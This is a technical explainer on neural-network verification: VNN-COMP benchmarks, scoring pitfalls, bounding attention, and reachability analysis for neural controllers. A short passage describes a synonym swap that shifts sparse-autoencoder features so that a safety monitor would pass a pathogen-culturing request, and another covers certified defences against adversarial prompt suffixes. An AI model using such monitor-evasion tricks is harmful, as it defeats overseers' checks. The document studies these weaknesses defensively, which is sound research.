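A change of 2/255 is two steps on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale. Widening the network more than doubled the timeouts at 2/255 and made no difference at 8/255. Timeouts were also rarer at 8/255, whereas for a single network they become more common as the allowed change grows. However, each network here was trained for its own level of change. Training for 8/255 probably leaves fewer unstable neurons, and it also lowers accuracy by about 26 percentage points. Width affected timeouts, but in these tests training affected them at least as much.

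The number of inputs doesn't reliably predict difficulty either. TinyImageNet has three times as many inputs as CIFAR-100 and twice as many classes, with networks of similar size, but the two leading tools, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, both solved more of it.

### How the choice of instances affects the percentages

The scores also depend on which problems the proposers leave out. For CIFAR-100, the α,β-CROWN team removed every instance that CROWN's bounds could prove without splitting, to make the benchmark harder. They kept a minority of false specifications, about 18%, to expose tools that report false proofs. They filtered TinyImageNet similarly. As expected, SuperSimple proved nothing on either benchmark.

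The 80% for CIFAR-100 is therefore a share of the problems that remained. Suppose that a fraction e of the original problems was easy enough to remove, and that a tool solves a fraction s of the rest. Its share of the original problems is

e + (1 − e)s.

If half of the problems were easy, a score of 80% on the benchmark would correspond to 90% overall. But the proposers trained these networks using CROWN's bounds, so neither figure would carry over to an ordinary image classifier of the same size.

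Challenging Certified Training shows how large the effect of selection can be. In Kaulen's full test, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 specifications, or 5%. For the competition he chose ten specifications per network: two that had taken under 10 seconds, two that had taken 10 to 100 seconds, three that had taken 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three that had timed out. Timeouts thus made up 30% of the benchmark. In the competition α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 instances, or 63%. The same tool on the same networks solves 95% of one collection and 63% of the other. (The average time limit was also shorter in the competition, at six minutes.)

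The 95% figure should also be read with caution because it includes specifications that are false. For the wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 60.3% of the test images and timed out on 14.3%. The network is therefore robust on between 60.3% and 74.6% of the images. That gap is large for someone deciding whether to use the network, and it is entirely due to images that the verifier could not settle in about 17 minutes each.

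Selection can also make a benchmark too easy. On the malware classifiers, SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 instances and α,β-CROWN solved all 150. Such a benchmark is a poor test of the best tools' limits, which is one reason Kaulen entered SuperSimple.

### ACAS Xu from 2017 to 2026

ACAS Xu allows the longest comparison because its networks and properties have not changed since 2017. Katz and colleagues needed between seconds and days per problem, and some of their runs never finished. By 2019, a program that split the inputs could solve 98% of the problems in a nearly identical set within an hour each.

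In 2025, the tools that solved all 186 instances within the 116-second limit were α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum. In 2026, they were α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck. α,β-CROWN typically took less than three seconds per instance, excluding about six seconds of start-up. In one of the hardest instances, the second property held. α,β-CROWN proved it in 12.9 seconds, PyRAT in 13.1, Vibecheck in 18.1, NeuralSAT in 43 and nnenum in 67. Several other tools, including CORA and NNV, reached no answer.

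Part of this speedup comes from better machines, since most teams now use graphics processors. But nnenum solved all 186 instances in 2025 without one, on a machine with 64 virtual processor cores, and PyRAT solved 185 on the same type of machine. A tool that kept all 64 cores busy for the full 116 seconds would use 7,424 core-seconds, or about two hours on a single core. A problem that took one day on one core in 2017 therefore now needs at most about a twelfth of that computing, and one that took several days needs a far smaller fraction. Faster cores explain some of the difference, though probably not most of it.

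A modern machine is not enough without a good way of splitting the problem. SuperSimple ran on the 64-core machine in 2026 with bounds developed after 2017 but no branch and bound, and it solved only 92 of the 186 instances.

The contribution of graphics processors is harder to isolate because the tools that use them also have different algorithms. On the hard instance above, α,β-CROWN was about five times faster than nnenum on a machine that costs the same to rent. It seems that better algorithms cut the time needed for the hardest problems from days to minutes, and that graphics processors helped cut it to seconds.

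Much of this progress came from splitting the five inputs efficiently, so it has helped less with large image classifiers.

### What the yearly scores show about the pace of progress

VNN-COMP has grown mainly in the number and variety of its problems. The main track had 12 benchmarks in 2024, 16 in 2025 and 24 in 2026, while the number of competing tools went from eight to seven to 13. The largest network in all three years was VGG-16, which entered in 2022. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks also date from 2022, and the current CIFAR-100 set keeps only two of its original four networks.

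The totals are not comparable from year to year, since the main track's benchmarks change. The share of the main track that α,β-CROWN solved fell from 95% in 2025 to 94% in 2026 because harder benchmarks, including the vision transformers and the traffic signs, had moved there from the extended track.

A fairer comparison uses only the 22 benchmarks across the two tracks that kept both their name and their number of instances. α,β-CROWN solved 2,939 of their 3,157 instances (93.1%) in 2025 and 2,972 (94.1%) in 2026. Faster hardware cannot explain the increase. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) lists the same three types of Amazon machine as the two later reports, and the α,β-CROWN team chose the same one every year.

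Almost all of the gain came from one benchmark, as α,β-CROWN's scores show:

| Benchmark | Instances | Solved in 2025 | Solved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 186 | 186 |
| VGG-16 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 129 (64.5%) | 160 (80.0%) |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 175 (87.5%) | 177 (88.5%) |
| CORA | 180 | 153 (85.0%) | 152 (84.4%) |
| YOLO (object detection) | 72 | 61 (84.7%) | 66 (91.7%) |
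| ml4acopf (power grids) | 69 | 63 (91.3%) | 68 (98.6%) |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 43 (95.6%) | 36 (80.0%) |

(On CIFAR-100 in 2025, NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 specifications. One of its methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, however, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29 specifications in the same set, so at least 19 of the reported proofs were wrong.)

Even the improvement on CIFAR-100 is somewhat uncertain, because many benchmarks use a new random sample of instances each year. This prevents teams from tuning their tools to known problems, but it adds noise. The traffic-sign benchmark uses only three images per network, each with five levels of permitted change, so α,β-CROWN's drop from 43 to 36 probably reflects a different choice of nine images.

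The CIFAR-100 sample appears to have changed as well. α,β-CROWN found 29 counterexamples on CIFAR-100 in 2025, while even SuperSimple's basic search found 33 in 2026. NeuralSAT's score rose from 112 to 137 on CIFAR-100 and fell from 153 to 136 on TinyImageNet, which would make sense if the CIFAR-100 sample had become easier and the TinyImageNet sample harder.

Most of α,β-CROWN's 15.5-point improvement is probably real, since with 200 random instances a year, the standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 4.4 percentage points. The one-point improvement on TinyImageNet is well within the noise, and so are the changes on CORA and YOLO.

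Benchmarks with fixed instances would avoid this problem, but the existing ones are too easy for the leading tools. ACAS Xu has not changed, and seven other benchmarks had the same numbers of true and false specifications in both years. These seven include LinearizeNN, on a controller for taxiing aircraft, and cersyve, on safety certificates for control systems. α,β-CROWN already solved every instance of all eight in 2025, so it had no room to improve.

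Other tools did improve on them. On the same type of machine, NNV went from 110 to 177 instances on ACAS Xu and from 41 to 60, the maximum, on LinearizeNN. PyRAT went from 40 to 163 of 194 instances on a benchmark of networks for computer systems, but its gains are harder to interpret because its team had also switched to a machine with a graphics processor. These results show that good methods are spreading to more tools, which matters to users, but they do not extend the limit of what any tool can prove.

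In both 2025 and 2026, the organisers listed benchmarks designed for tracking progress among their ideas for future competitions. Until such benchmarks exist, the scores support only a modest estimate of the current pace of progress. In one year, the best tool improved substantially on one set of medium-sized image classifiers, and its results elsewhere changed little.

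## How far is verification from transformers and language models?

Language models are transformers, networks that pass information between the pieces of their input through a mechanism called attention. The transformers in VNN-COMP's robustness benchmark have about 70,000 parameters each, and the leading tool proves the specification for roughly three in five images. For language models, proofs so far cover single layers or other parts of the model. Verifiers do not yet scale to the full model, according to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026), whose main test case was GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters.

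### Two very small vision transformers

The α,β-CROWN team built the benchmark from two vision transformers that classify small colour photographs. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a *token*, much as a language model treats a word or part of a word. One network has two layers and divides each image into four patches, and the other has three layers and uses 16 patches. Both have three attention heads, which each compute attention separately. The networks have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters and classify about 60% and 62% of test images correctly.

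Ladner and colleagues explain that the team kept the networks shallow and narrow because vision transformers are hard to verify. The team also replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation. Layer normalisation divides each token's values by their own spread, so a verifier has to bound a division whose numerator and denominator both depend on the input. After training, batch normalisation applies the same fixed scaling to every input, a linear step that adds no error. Language models generally use layer normalisation or a close relative, so the benchmark leaves out one of the difficulties of verifying them.

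The specification allows every pixel value to change by 1/255, which is one brightness step. The time limit is 100 seconds. The team discarded images for which a search with 1,000 restarts found a counterexample, and images that simple CROWN-style bounds could verify. It then chose 100 of the remaining images at random for each network.

The results show no sign of progress between 2025 and 2026. The best tool solved 62.5% of the instances in 2025. In 2026 the best tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 123 of 200, or 61.5%, ahead of Vibecheck with 111, PyRAT with 70, NeuralSAT with 63 and n2v with 20.

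A sixth tool, ACT from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 instances in 2026. The result is probably not a breakthrough. ACT took between 0.8 and 1.5 seconds on each instance, while α,β-CROWN needed about a second for some and more than a minute for others. On the CIFAR-100 image classifiers, ACT proved only 35 specifications, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. ACT also gave ten incorrect results across the main track. The benchmark excludes images with known counterexamples, so a tool that always answered "verified" would also have scored 100%. According to its own description, the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools.

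Transformers are easier to verify when few inputs vary. Another benchmark, cGAN, contains eight networks that generate a camera image and then estimate the distance to a vehicle in it. They have 500,000 to 68 million parameters, and some are vision transformers, but each has only five inputs. α,β-CROWN solved 20 of the 21 instances.

### Why attention is harder to bound than ReLU

In an attention head, each token i has a query vector qᵢ, a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ, all of them linear functions of the token's current representation. The head computes

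sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d,  aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ),  oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ,

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The score sᵢⱼ measures how relevant token j is to token i. The second step, called *softmax*, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output oᵢ is the weighted average of the values.

*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) attributes the extra difficulty to softmax and to bilinear terms, which are products of two input-dependent quantities. An attention head produces these terms when it multiplies queries by keys, and then attention weights by values. In a ReLU network, every multiplication involves a fixed weight, so verifiers can propagate bounds through it exactly.

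If x and y each range from −1 to 1, the tightest linear bounds on their product allow any value from −1 to 1 at x = y = 0, where the true product is 0. For a ReLU with the same input range, the error is at most 0.5, and splitting the range at 0 removes it. Splitting the range of x in half only halves the product's error, and further splits never bring it to zero. Each attention score in GPT-2 is a sum of 64 such products, and every head computes a score for each pair of tokens it compares.

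Softmax adds a different problem, because each weight depends on all the scores. If two tokens have scores that can each lie between −1 and 1, either weight can be anything from 0.12 to 0.88. If both tokens have the value 10, the output is always 10, since the weights add up to 1. A verifier that bounds the weights separately allows both to be small or both to be large, so it can only show that the output lies between 2.4 and 17.6.

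Better methods keep track of this dependence. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) expresses all the weights through the same underlying variables, so they cannot vary independently. Another approach is to find the extreme outputs exactly. If the values are fixed and only the scores vary, the average is largest when every token with an above-average value has its score at the upper limit and every other token has its score at the lower limit. With the tokens sorted by value, a verifier only has to check about as many combinations as there are tokens. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) uses exact optimisation of softmax to tighten transformer bounds. But in a real network the values vary along with the scores, so some error remains at every layer and carries into later ones.

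### What the safeNLP benchmark proves

VNN-COMP also has a text benchmark, safeNLP. It uses two collections of sentences, one about people asking whether they are talking to a robot and the other about medical queries to chatbots. A language model called Sentence-BERT turns each sentence into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, which has 30 entries in this benchmark. A small network with 128 hidden ReLU neurons then sorts the embeddings into two classes. Only this small network is part of the verification problem.

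*NLP verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) presents the general method behind the benchmark. For each sentence in the class of interest, the proposers generated variants with the same meaning by altering letters and words and by having another language model rephrase the sentence. They then embedded the variants and drew the smallest box that contained all the embeddings. The specification requires the classifier to label every point in the box correctly. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled all 1,080 instances within the 20-second limit, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for 662.

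A proof covers every point in the box, but it does not establish which sentences have embeddings there. The generated variants do, but they are finite in number and could be checked by running the classifier on each. The proof adds something only for other sentences, and whether a new paraphrase has an embedding in the box depends on Sentence-BERT, about which nothing is proved. Similarly, each counterexample is a point in the box that the classifier gets wrong, but there may be no sentence with that embedding.

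The proposers suggest using verified classifiers to filter the inputs to larger language systems. The guarantee would then cover the filter's decisions about embeddings, but not what the larger system writes.

### What researchers have certified about language models

A verifier could in principle check a language model by trying every sequence of tokens up to a given length, but a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 10⁹⁰ sequences of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that any sound method that only runs the model and observes its outputs must try them all in the worst case. A practical verifier therefore needs to use the model's internals and a set of inputs with some structure it can exploit.

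*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does this for individual attention layers. Researchers often observe that a head attends to certain tokens in one particular text, and the method checks whether this holds for every small change to the numbers entering the attention calculation. The tests on GPT-2's first layer covered 480 queries (five text samples, 12 heads and eight positions) and took about a second per sample. The proof for that layer started from the output of layer normalisation, so it did not have to bound that step. Further tests covered the second layer of GPT-2 and of the larger GPT-2 medium. CROWN's bounds were tighter than interval bounds on small models but looser on GPT-2, so methods that do well on small networks may do worse on large ones.

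Ladner and Althoff certified how closely an interpretable stand-in matches the layer it represents. Researchers train these stand-ins, such as sparse autoencoders, to reproduce a layer's computation using features that people can label. In one of Ladner and Althoff's examples, replacing a word with a synonym changed the features for a sentence about culturing a pathogen into features about workplace culture. A monitor that relied on those features would have let the request through.

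For each layer of GPT-2, Ladner and Althoff bounded how far any coordinate of the stand-in's output could be from the true value, over every point in a set of internal states. The bound grew in later layers, but so did the errors found by direct attacks, so loose bounds were not the only cause. Retraining one stand-in with verification in mind cut its bound by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of its 20 most active features could be proved to stay among the top 20 under paraphrasing.

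The sets of internal states came from running sampled paraphrases through GPT-2 and enclosing the results at each layer, because bounds on the effect of all paraphrases became too loose when computed from the input onward. Linking the layers would require proving that each layer's possible outputs fall within the set assumed for the next. At layer 6, the assumed set was about five times too small.

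Replacing a single word with a synonym also changed GPT-2's predicted next word in 21% of cases. The model is not robust on those sentences, so no verifier could prove that it is. Verifying such a model would require retraining it as well as better tools.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) narrows the problem by extracting the part of a transformer responsible for one task and using a solver to check claims about it, such as whether it matches a simpler description of its behaviour. The claims cover only a finite set of task inputs and a chosen list of candidate output tokens, and do not extend to the model's behaviour on other text.

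*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2024), by Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, offers a guarantee for language systems that doesn't require bounding a network. Their method runs a safety filter on a prompt and on every version of it with up to d tokens removed from the end, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version. If the filter flags the original harmful prompt, the method still rejects it after an attacker adds up to d tokens to the end, because one of the shortened versions is the original. This holds however large the filter is, but only for harmful prompts that the filter already recognises. Each prompt takes d + 1 runs of the filter. If an attacker can insert tokens anywhere, the number of runs rises steeply. Checking every way of removing up to three tokens from a 50-token prompt takes 20,876 runs.

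### More memory and tighter bounds

α,β-CROWN normally keeps a network's weights and the coefficients of its linear bounds on one graphics processor, whose memory limits the size of the network. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, tested two ways of spreading them over two processors.

The first method splits both the weights and the bound calculations across processors. On a network with about 1.1 billion parameters (4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons), it reduced peak memory per processor from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. The experiment measured memory use and did not test whether the bounds could prove anything useful. On deeper networks, the method falls back on intervals for some inner layers. This changed the bounds by up to 792 on a small six-layer digit classifier, compared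 with about 6 on a four-layer one.

In the second method, each processor stores only part of the weights and assembles each full layer only while it needs it. This produces the same bounds as a single processor and reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used it to complete a proof for the larger of the two CIFAR-100 classifiers, which has 3.8 million parameters. They also found that the adjustable slopes of the linear bounds took up more memory than the weights during branch and bound, so dividing the weights does not remove the main bottleneck. Extra memory also does not reduce the number of cases that branch and bound has to check.

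Tighter propagation can reduce the overestimate in a verifier's bounds. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers perturbations of limited Euclidean size, which form a ball around the original input. Most verifiers enclose such a ball in a box at each layer. In n dimensions, the corners of that box are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or about 55 times as far for a small colour image with 3,072 values.

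Chiu and colleagues instead keep the stretched and tilted shape that a layer gives the ball. On five networks that classify digits and small photographs, this raised the share of images classified correctly and proven robust by 17% to 57.5% over earlier methods, and by 27% to 63.5% with branch and bound. They argue that Euclidean distance is the natural measure for changes in a model's internal representations, which would make the method relevant to embeddings, but none of the five networks is a transformer.

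### Statistical guarantees and their price

Methods based on sampling only need to run a network, so they work at any size where running it is affordable. *Randomised smoothing* adds random noise to an input many times and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 that if the top answer has probability at least p > ½ under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, it stays the top answer for every input within Euclidean distance

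R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Since p has to be estimated from samples, the result holds only with a chosen level of confidence. If all of 100,000 noisy runs agree, one can say with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99993, which gives R = 3.8σ. More noise gives a larger radius, but it also hides the content of the input and lowers accuracy. The guarantee applies to the majority vote and not to a single run of the original network, so a user who wants it must pay for many runs per input. In text, the noise has to be added to embeddings or replaced by something like random deletion of words.

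*Conformal prediction* gives a probabilistic guarantee. It runs the network on sample inputs and scores each result, for example by how far the output strays from a predicted range. If a new input comes from the same source as a sample of 1,000, the probability that its score exceeds all the sample scores is at most 1 in 1,001. This holds for a network of any size or design. But a service with a million requests a day could exceed the highest sample score about a thousand times daily, and the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who looks for these exceptions, because the attacker's inputs don't come from the same source.

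NNV's probabilistic mode uses conformal prediction, and the competition counted its results as proofs. Kaulen and colleagues report that it scales better to larger networks and input sizes.

### Short proofs from understanding a model

An explanation of how a network works can sometimes replace checking an enormous number of cases. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using one-layer transformers they trained to output the largest of several numbers. With four numbers between 0 and 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running the model on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but each additional number requires 64 times as many runs.

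The trained models attend most strongly to the largest number and then copy it. A proof can use this mechanism by considering combinations of the largest number, its strongest competitor, and the last number, which determines where the head attends. That leaves on the order of 64³, or 262,144, combinations. The result is a lower bound on accuracy over all inputs, and it can be well below the true accuracy. The team compared 102 proof strategies on 151 models. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds, and a more faithful understanding of the mechanism gave stronger ones.

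The main obstacle was that parts of the weights followed no recognisable pattern. Each part had little effect in practice, but a proof has to assume the worst case for every one, and these worst cases add up. A follow-up by Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024), studied small networks trained on problems from abstract algebra. Their proofs took 30% of the time needed to try every input, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks.

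With this approach, people or other AI systems must understand the model before they can prove anything about it, and the examples are toy tasks with a known right answer. Even the shorter proof would not transfer easily to GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, because the cube of that number is about 10¹⁴.

### Why the size ratio does not measure the gap

The largest open-weight language models have about a trillion parameters. How many times larger this is than a verified network depends on which proof one takes as the comparison:

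| What the proofs cover | Parameters | Ratio to one trillion |
|---|---|---|
| safeNLP: the label of every point in a box of embeddings | 4,000 | 250 million |
| Vision transformers: the label when each pixel value changes by one step | 70,000 | 14 million |
| One GPT-2 attention layer: where heads attend, after small internal changes | 2.4 million | 420,000 |
| VGG-16: the label, when from one to all of the pixel values change slightly | 138 million | 7,000 |

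The smallest ratio comes from VGG-16, and some of its specifications vary only one input, so it does not follow that verification is a factor of 7,000 away from language models.

A ratio of sizes can also understate how much more computing verification would need. Each additional unstable neuron can double the number of cases, and 14 million is about 24 doublings, so in the worst case 14 million times as much computing would handle only about 24 more unstable neurons. GPT-2 has 36,864 neurons outside its attention layers, and these neurons process every token. Their activation function is curved, so splitting would never make the bounds exact.

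The ratio may exaggerate the difficulty in some respects. Many of the largest models divide their layers into "experts" and use only a few of them for each token, so processing a token involves only a minority of the parameters. But a verifier would have to include every expert that any input in the region could activate.

The specifications differ even more than the sizes. "The answer does not help someone make a weapon" is harder to write as a formula than "the label stays the same", which is one reason some safety proposals would verify a smaller component instead of the language model. The proofs in the table also all concern a single pass through a network. A language model writes one token at a time and adds each token to its next input, so a guarantee about a 500-token answer would have to cover 500 passes, with any uncertainty from one carrying over to the next. Far smaller networks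 present the same difficulty when they control physical systems, because their earlier outputs affect their later inputs.

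## Why is a network harder to verify when it controls a moving system?

A controller's output changes the state that the controller reads next. A verifier therefore has to follow a set of states through many passes of the same network, and any overestimate in one pass widens the set that enters the next. This makes even small networks hard to verify. Sasaki and colleagues report that no controller in the 2026 AINNCS category had more than a thousand neurons, yet one of the 12 benchmarks remained unsolved and most of the tools failed on another.

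### The control loop

TORA, one of these benchmarks, is a cart on a spring with a rotating arm inside it. The controller turns the arm to bring the cart to rest. Four numbers describe the system at any moment: the cart's position x₁ and velocity x₂, and the arm's angle x₃ and angular velocity x₄. The state dimension is therefore four. At the start of each control period, the controller samples the state and the network computes an action u. The action then stays fixed until the next sample, one second later in one version, while the cart and arm (the plant) move according to

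dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₁ + 0.1 sin x₃, dx₃/dt = x₄, dx₄/dt = u.

The specification gives each of the four variables a starting range of width 0.1. From every state in this initial set, all four must stay between −2 and 2 for 20 seconds, or 20 control periods.

Holding the action fixed can change how a system behaves. Suppose that dx/dt = u and the controller sets u = −x. If the controller responds continuously, x decays to zero. If it holds each action for T seconds, x becomes (1 − T)x after one period, so x overshoots zero when T is above 1, and its magnitude grows without limit when T is above 2. A proof about continuous control may therefore not hold for a controller that holds its actions. This is why immrax, which assumes continuous control, returned a different verdict from the other tools on the single pendulum.

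### Computing the reachable set

Complete verifiers exist for a ReLU network on its own, but not for nonlinear control systems in general. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) notes that whether such a system can reach a given state is undecidable, so no program can answer the question correctly in every case. Tools instead over-approximate the set of reachable states. If this larger set contains no unsafe state, the system is safe.

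The computation repeats two steps in each control period:

1. The tool bounds the network's output over the current set of states, which gives a set of possible actions.
2. The tool encloses every solution of the differential equations that starts from one of these states with one of these actions.

The set at the end of one period becomes the starting set for the next. The enclosure also has to cover the time between samples, because a vehicle could hit an obstacle then. A common way to compute the enclosure is to expand the solution as a polynomial in time and add an interval that bounds the omitted terms. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) treats the held action as an extra state variable that stays constant during the period, so a standard solver can handle it.

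### What happens when the dependence is lost

A system with a single state variable shows what can go wrong between the two steps. Suppose each control period changes x to x + u, and the controller sets u = −0.5x. The new state is then 0.5x, so the width of any set of states halves every control period.

If x starts between −0.5 and 0.5, the action u lies between −0.25 and 0.25. If the tool passes on only these two ranges, it computes a range of −0.75 to 0.75 for x + u, so the width grows from 1 to 1.5. The upper end would require x = 0.5 and u = 0.25 together, but at x = 0.5 the controller outputs −0.25. Repeating this error multiplies the width by 1.5 at every step. After ten steps, the true width is about 0.001 and the computed width is about 58. Both ranges were exact at the first step, so a better verifier for the network alone would not have helped.

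*Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023) gives a similar example with two state variables. The controlled system is stable, but an analysis that ignores how the action depends on the state cannot show this. Substituting the controller's formula into the equations before computing bounds makes it possible to show stability.

Wang and colleagues tested the effect on neural controllers. They joined α,β-CROWN, the leading open-loop verifier, to Flow\*, an established tool for differential equations, and passed only ranges between them. The combination settled 2 of 30 problems. Their own tool, POLAR-Express, tracks the dependence and settled all 30. They chose the problems and the settings, but tuning alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. CROWN-Reach, a later tool from the α,β-CROWN team, combines the linear bounds symbolically with the plant's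 equations and settled 21 of the 22 instances reported for it in 2026.

### Taylor models and polynomial zonotopes

A tool can preserve the action's dependence on the state by writing both in terms of the same variable. In the example, let x = 0.5α, where α lies between −1 and 1. Then u = −0.25α and x + u = 0.25α. This gives the exact width, 0.5, and the width remains exact at every later step.

Neural controllers are not linear, so tools approximate them with polynomials. A *Taylor model* is a polynomial plus an interval that bounds its error. For inputs near zero, the sigmoid function equals 0.5 + 0.25x − 0.0208x³ plus a small error. POLAR-Express carries Taylor models through each layer of the network and then through the equations of the system it controls. This expresses every later state as a polynomial in the initial state, plus an error interval.

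CORA uses *polynomial zonotopes*, which extend ordinary zonotopes by allowing products and powers of the multipliers, such as α₁³α₂, so they can represent curved sets. For example, the points (α, α²) form a parabola, which an ordinary zonotope could only enclose in a larger shape. Kochdumper and colleagues use the same α's for the states and the actions, which preserves the dependence between them.

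The method replaces each unstable ReLU with a quadratic function. For inputs from −1 to 1, this is 0.25x² + 0.5x + 0.25, which lies above the ReLU by at most 0.25. The parallel lines of an ordinary zonotope leave a band 0.5 high over the same range, so the quadratic halves the uncertainty.

It is unclear which representation is better. On a cruise-control problem, Kochdumper and colleagues list 2 seconds for polynomial zonotopes and 312 seconds for POLAR, the predecessor of POLAR-Express, but they took the POLAR time from an earlier publication. A year later, Wang and colleagues measured 3.7 seconds for CORA and 2.8 seconds for POLAR-Express.

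### How the remaining error compounds

Polynomials cannot track the dependence perfectly. Passing a quadratic through another quadratic doubles the degree, so a controller with three such layers would produce a polynomial of degree 8 after one control period and about a billion after ten. Tools have to drop most of the polynomial's terms and enlarge the set to compensate.

How fast this error grows depends on how the tool stores it. Suppose each step of the one-variable example adds an error of width 0.001. If the tool tracks how each error affects both the state and the action, old errors halve at every step and the total width never exceeds 0.002. If it stores them as plain intervals, old errors grow by 50% at every step, and the total width reaches 0.11 after ten steps and 6.6 after twenty. Kochdumper and colleagues observed this kind of rapid growth in the remainders of Taylor models.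 Polynomial zonotopes reduce this growth by storing the errors as vectors that states and actions share.

Boxes cause another kind of growth, called the *wrapping effect*. If a square turns by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide. After eight such turns the square is back in its original position, but a tool that draws a new box after every turn ends with a box 16 times as wide. This matters for TORA, because the position and velocity of a cart on a spring rotate around each other in a similar way. Combining the eight turns first and drawing one box at the end avoids the growth. POLAR-Express handles its error terms this way within the network, although the computing time rises with the square of the number of layers.

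Even small overestimates compound over many steps. If the computed set becomes 1% too wide at each step, it will be 1.6 times as wide as it should be after 50 steps and 145 times as wide after 500. The competition's cruise-control benchmark has 50 steps, and CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, has 500.

In practice the growth rate rises with the width, because approximations of curved functions get worse over wider ranges. Suppose the width w becomes 0.5w + w² at each step, where the first term is the true contraction and the second is the approximation error. A set that starts with width 0.4 shrinks towards zero, but one that starts with width 0.6 grows to 0.97 after three steps and about 83 after seven. A modest difference in initial width can therefore determine whether a proof succeeds.

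*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* measured this pattern on TORA, with an initial set 82 times as wide as the published one. It compared Taylor polynomials, which are most accurate near one point, with Chebyshev polynomials, which fit a function across a whole range. The two computed sets differed by at most 10% through the fifth step. By the ninth, the Taylor set was 3.6 times as wide as the Chebyshev set, and at the tenth it grew too large to be useful. The Chebyshev set remained usable for all ten steps but was about eight times as wide as the true one.

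For a single function, a Chebyshev polynomial can be far more accurate than a Taylor polynomial. On the sigmoid between −4 and 4, a Taylor polynomial of degree ten is wrong by up to 3.46, although the function only varies between 0 and 1. The Chebyshev polynomial is wrong by at most 0.00044. In the closed loop, however, switching to Chebyshev polynomials enlarged the largest initial set the method could handle by only 5% on cruise control and by 34% to 67% on TORA. In the same experiments, both methods were limited by enclosing the errors in a new box at every step. On some systems, both computed sets exploded even though the true sets shrank to a point.

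Statistical methods can avoid this accumulation of error. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024) describes one such tool, GoTube, which builds its enclosure by solving optimisation problems over the trajectories instead of passing a set from step to step. Its guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

### Splitting the initial set

A tool can also split the initial set into smaller pieces and verify each one separately. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) does this to keep bounds tight when the initial set is large. In the one-variable example, a tool that ignores the dependence needs about 58 pieces to keep each piece no wider than 1 after ten steps, and more than 3,300 after twenty.

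The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of variables that are split. Dividing the ranges of six variables into ten pieces each makes a million runs, which would take almost 12 days on one processor core at one second per run. Tools therefore split only the variables that matter most. On a quadrotor benchmark with six uncertain starting values, CROWN-Reach split the ranges of four, making 8 × 8 × 8 × 2 = 1,024 pieces, and took almost an hour.

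More precise methods need fewer pieces. For one TORA controller, JuliaReach used 240 pieces and CROWN-Reach used 12. Kochdumper and colleagues, who include a JuliaReach developer, say JuliaReach loses dependencies when it converts Taylor models into zonotopes, which probably explains part of the difference.

Splitting the initial set does not remove uncertainty that enters later. In VerticalCAS, the aircraft benchmark, the pilot can choose among up to three accelerations at each step, which allows up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences over ten steps. The tools that attempted the benchmark in 2026 avoided having to cover all these sequences by assuming a fixed rule, such as always choosing the middle acceleration.

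### Network, plant, horizon or specification?

Some benchmarks help separate the sources of difficulty. The navigation benchmark isolates the effect of training by using two controllers of the same size for the same robot. One was trained in the standard way, and the other was trained to be robust to small changes in its input. CORA verified the robust controller in 2.3 seconds and the standard one in 412 seconds. CROWN-Reach needed 25 pieces for the robust controller and 640 for the standard one.

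The two pendulum benchmarks show how the plant affects verification. Both have controllers trained in the same way and a horizon of 20 steps, but the second pendulum has an extra link, which doubles the state dimension to four and makes the equations much more complicated. JuliaReach verified the single pendulum with 12 pieces in 4 seconds. For one double-pendulum controller it needed 72 pieces and 14 minutes, so each piece took over 30 times as long. The specifications also differ, but that probably doesn't explain most of the slowdown. If a plant drives nearby states apart, the true reachable set also grows, and a better representation can't prevent that.

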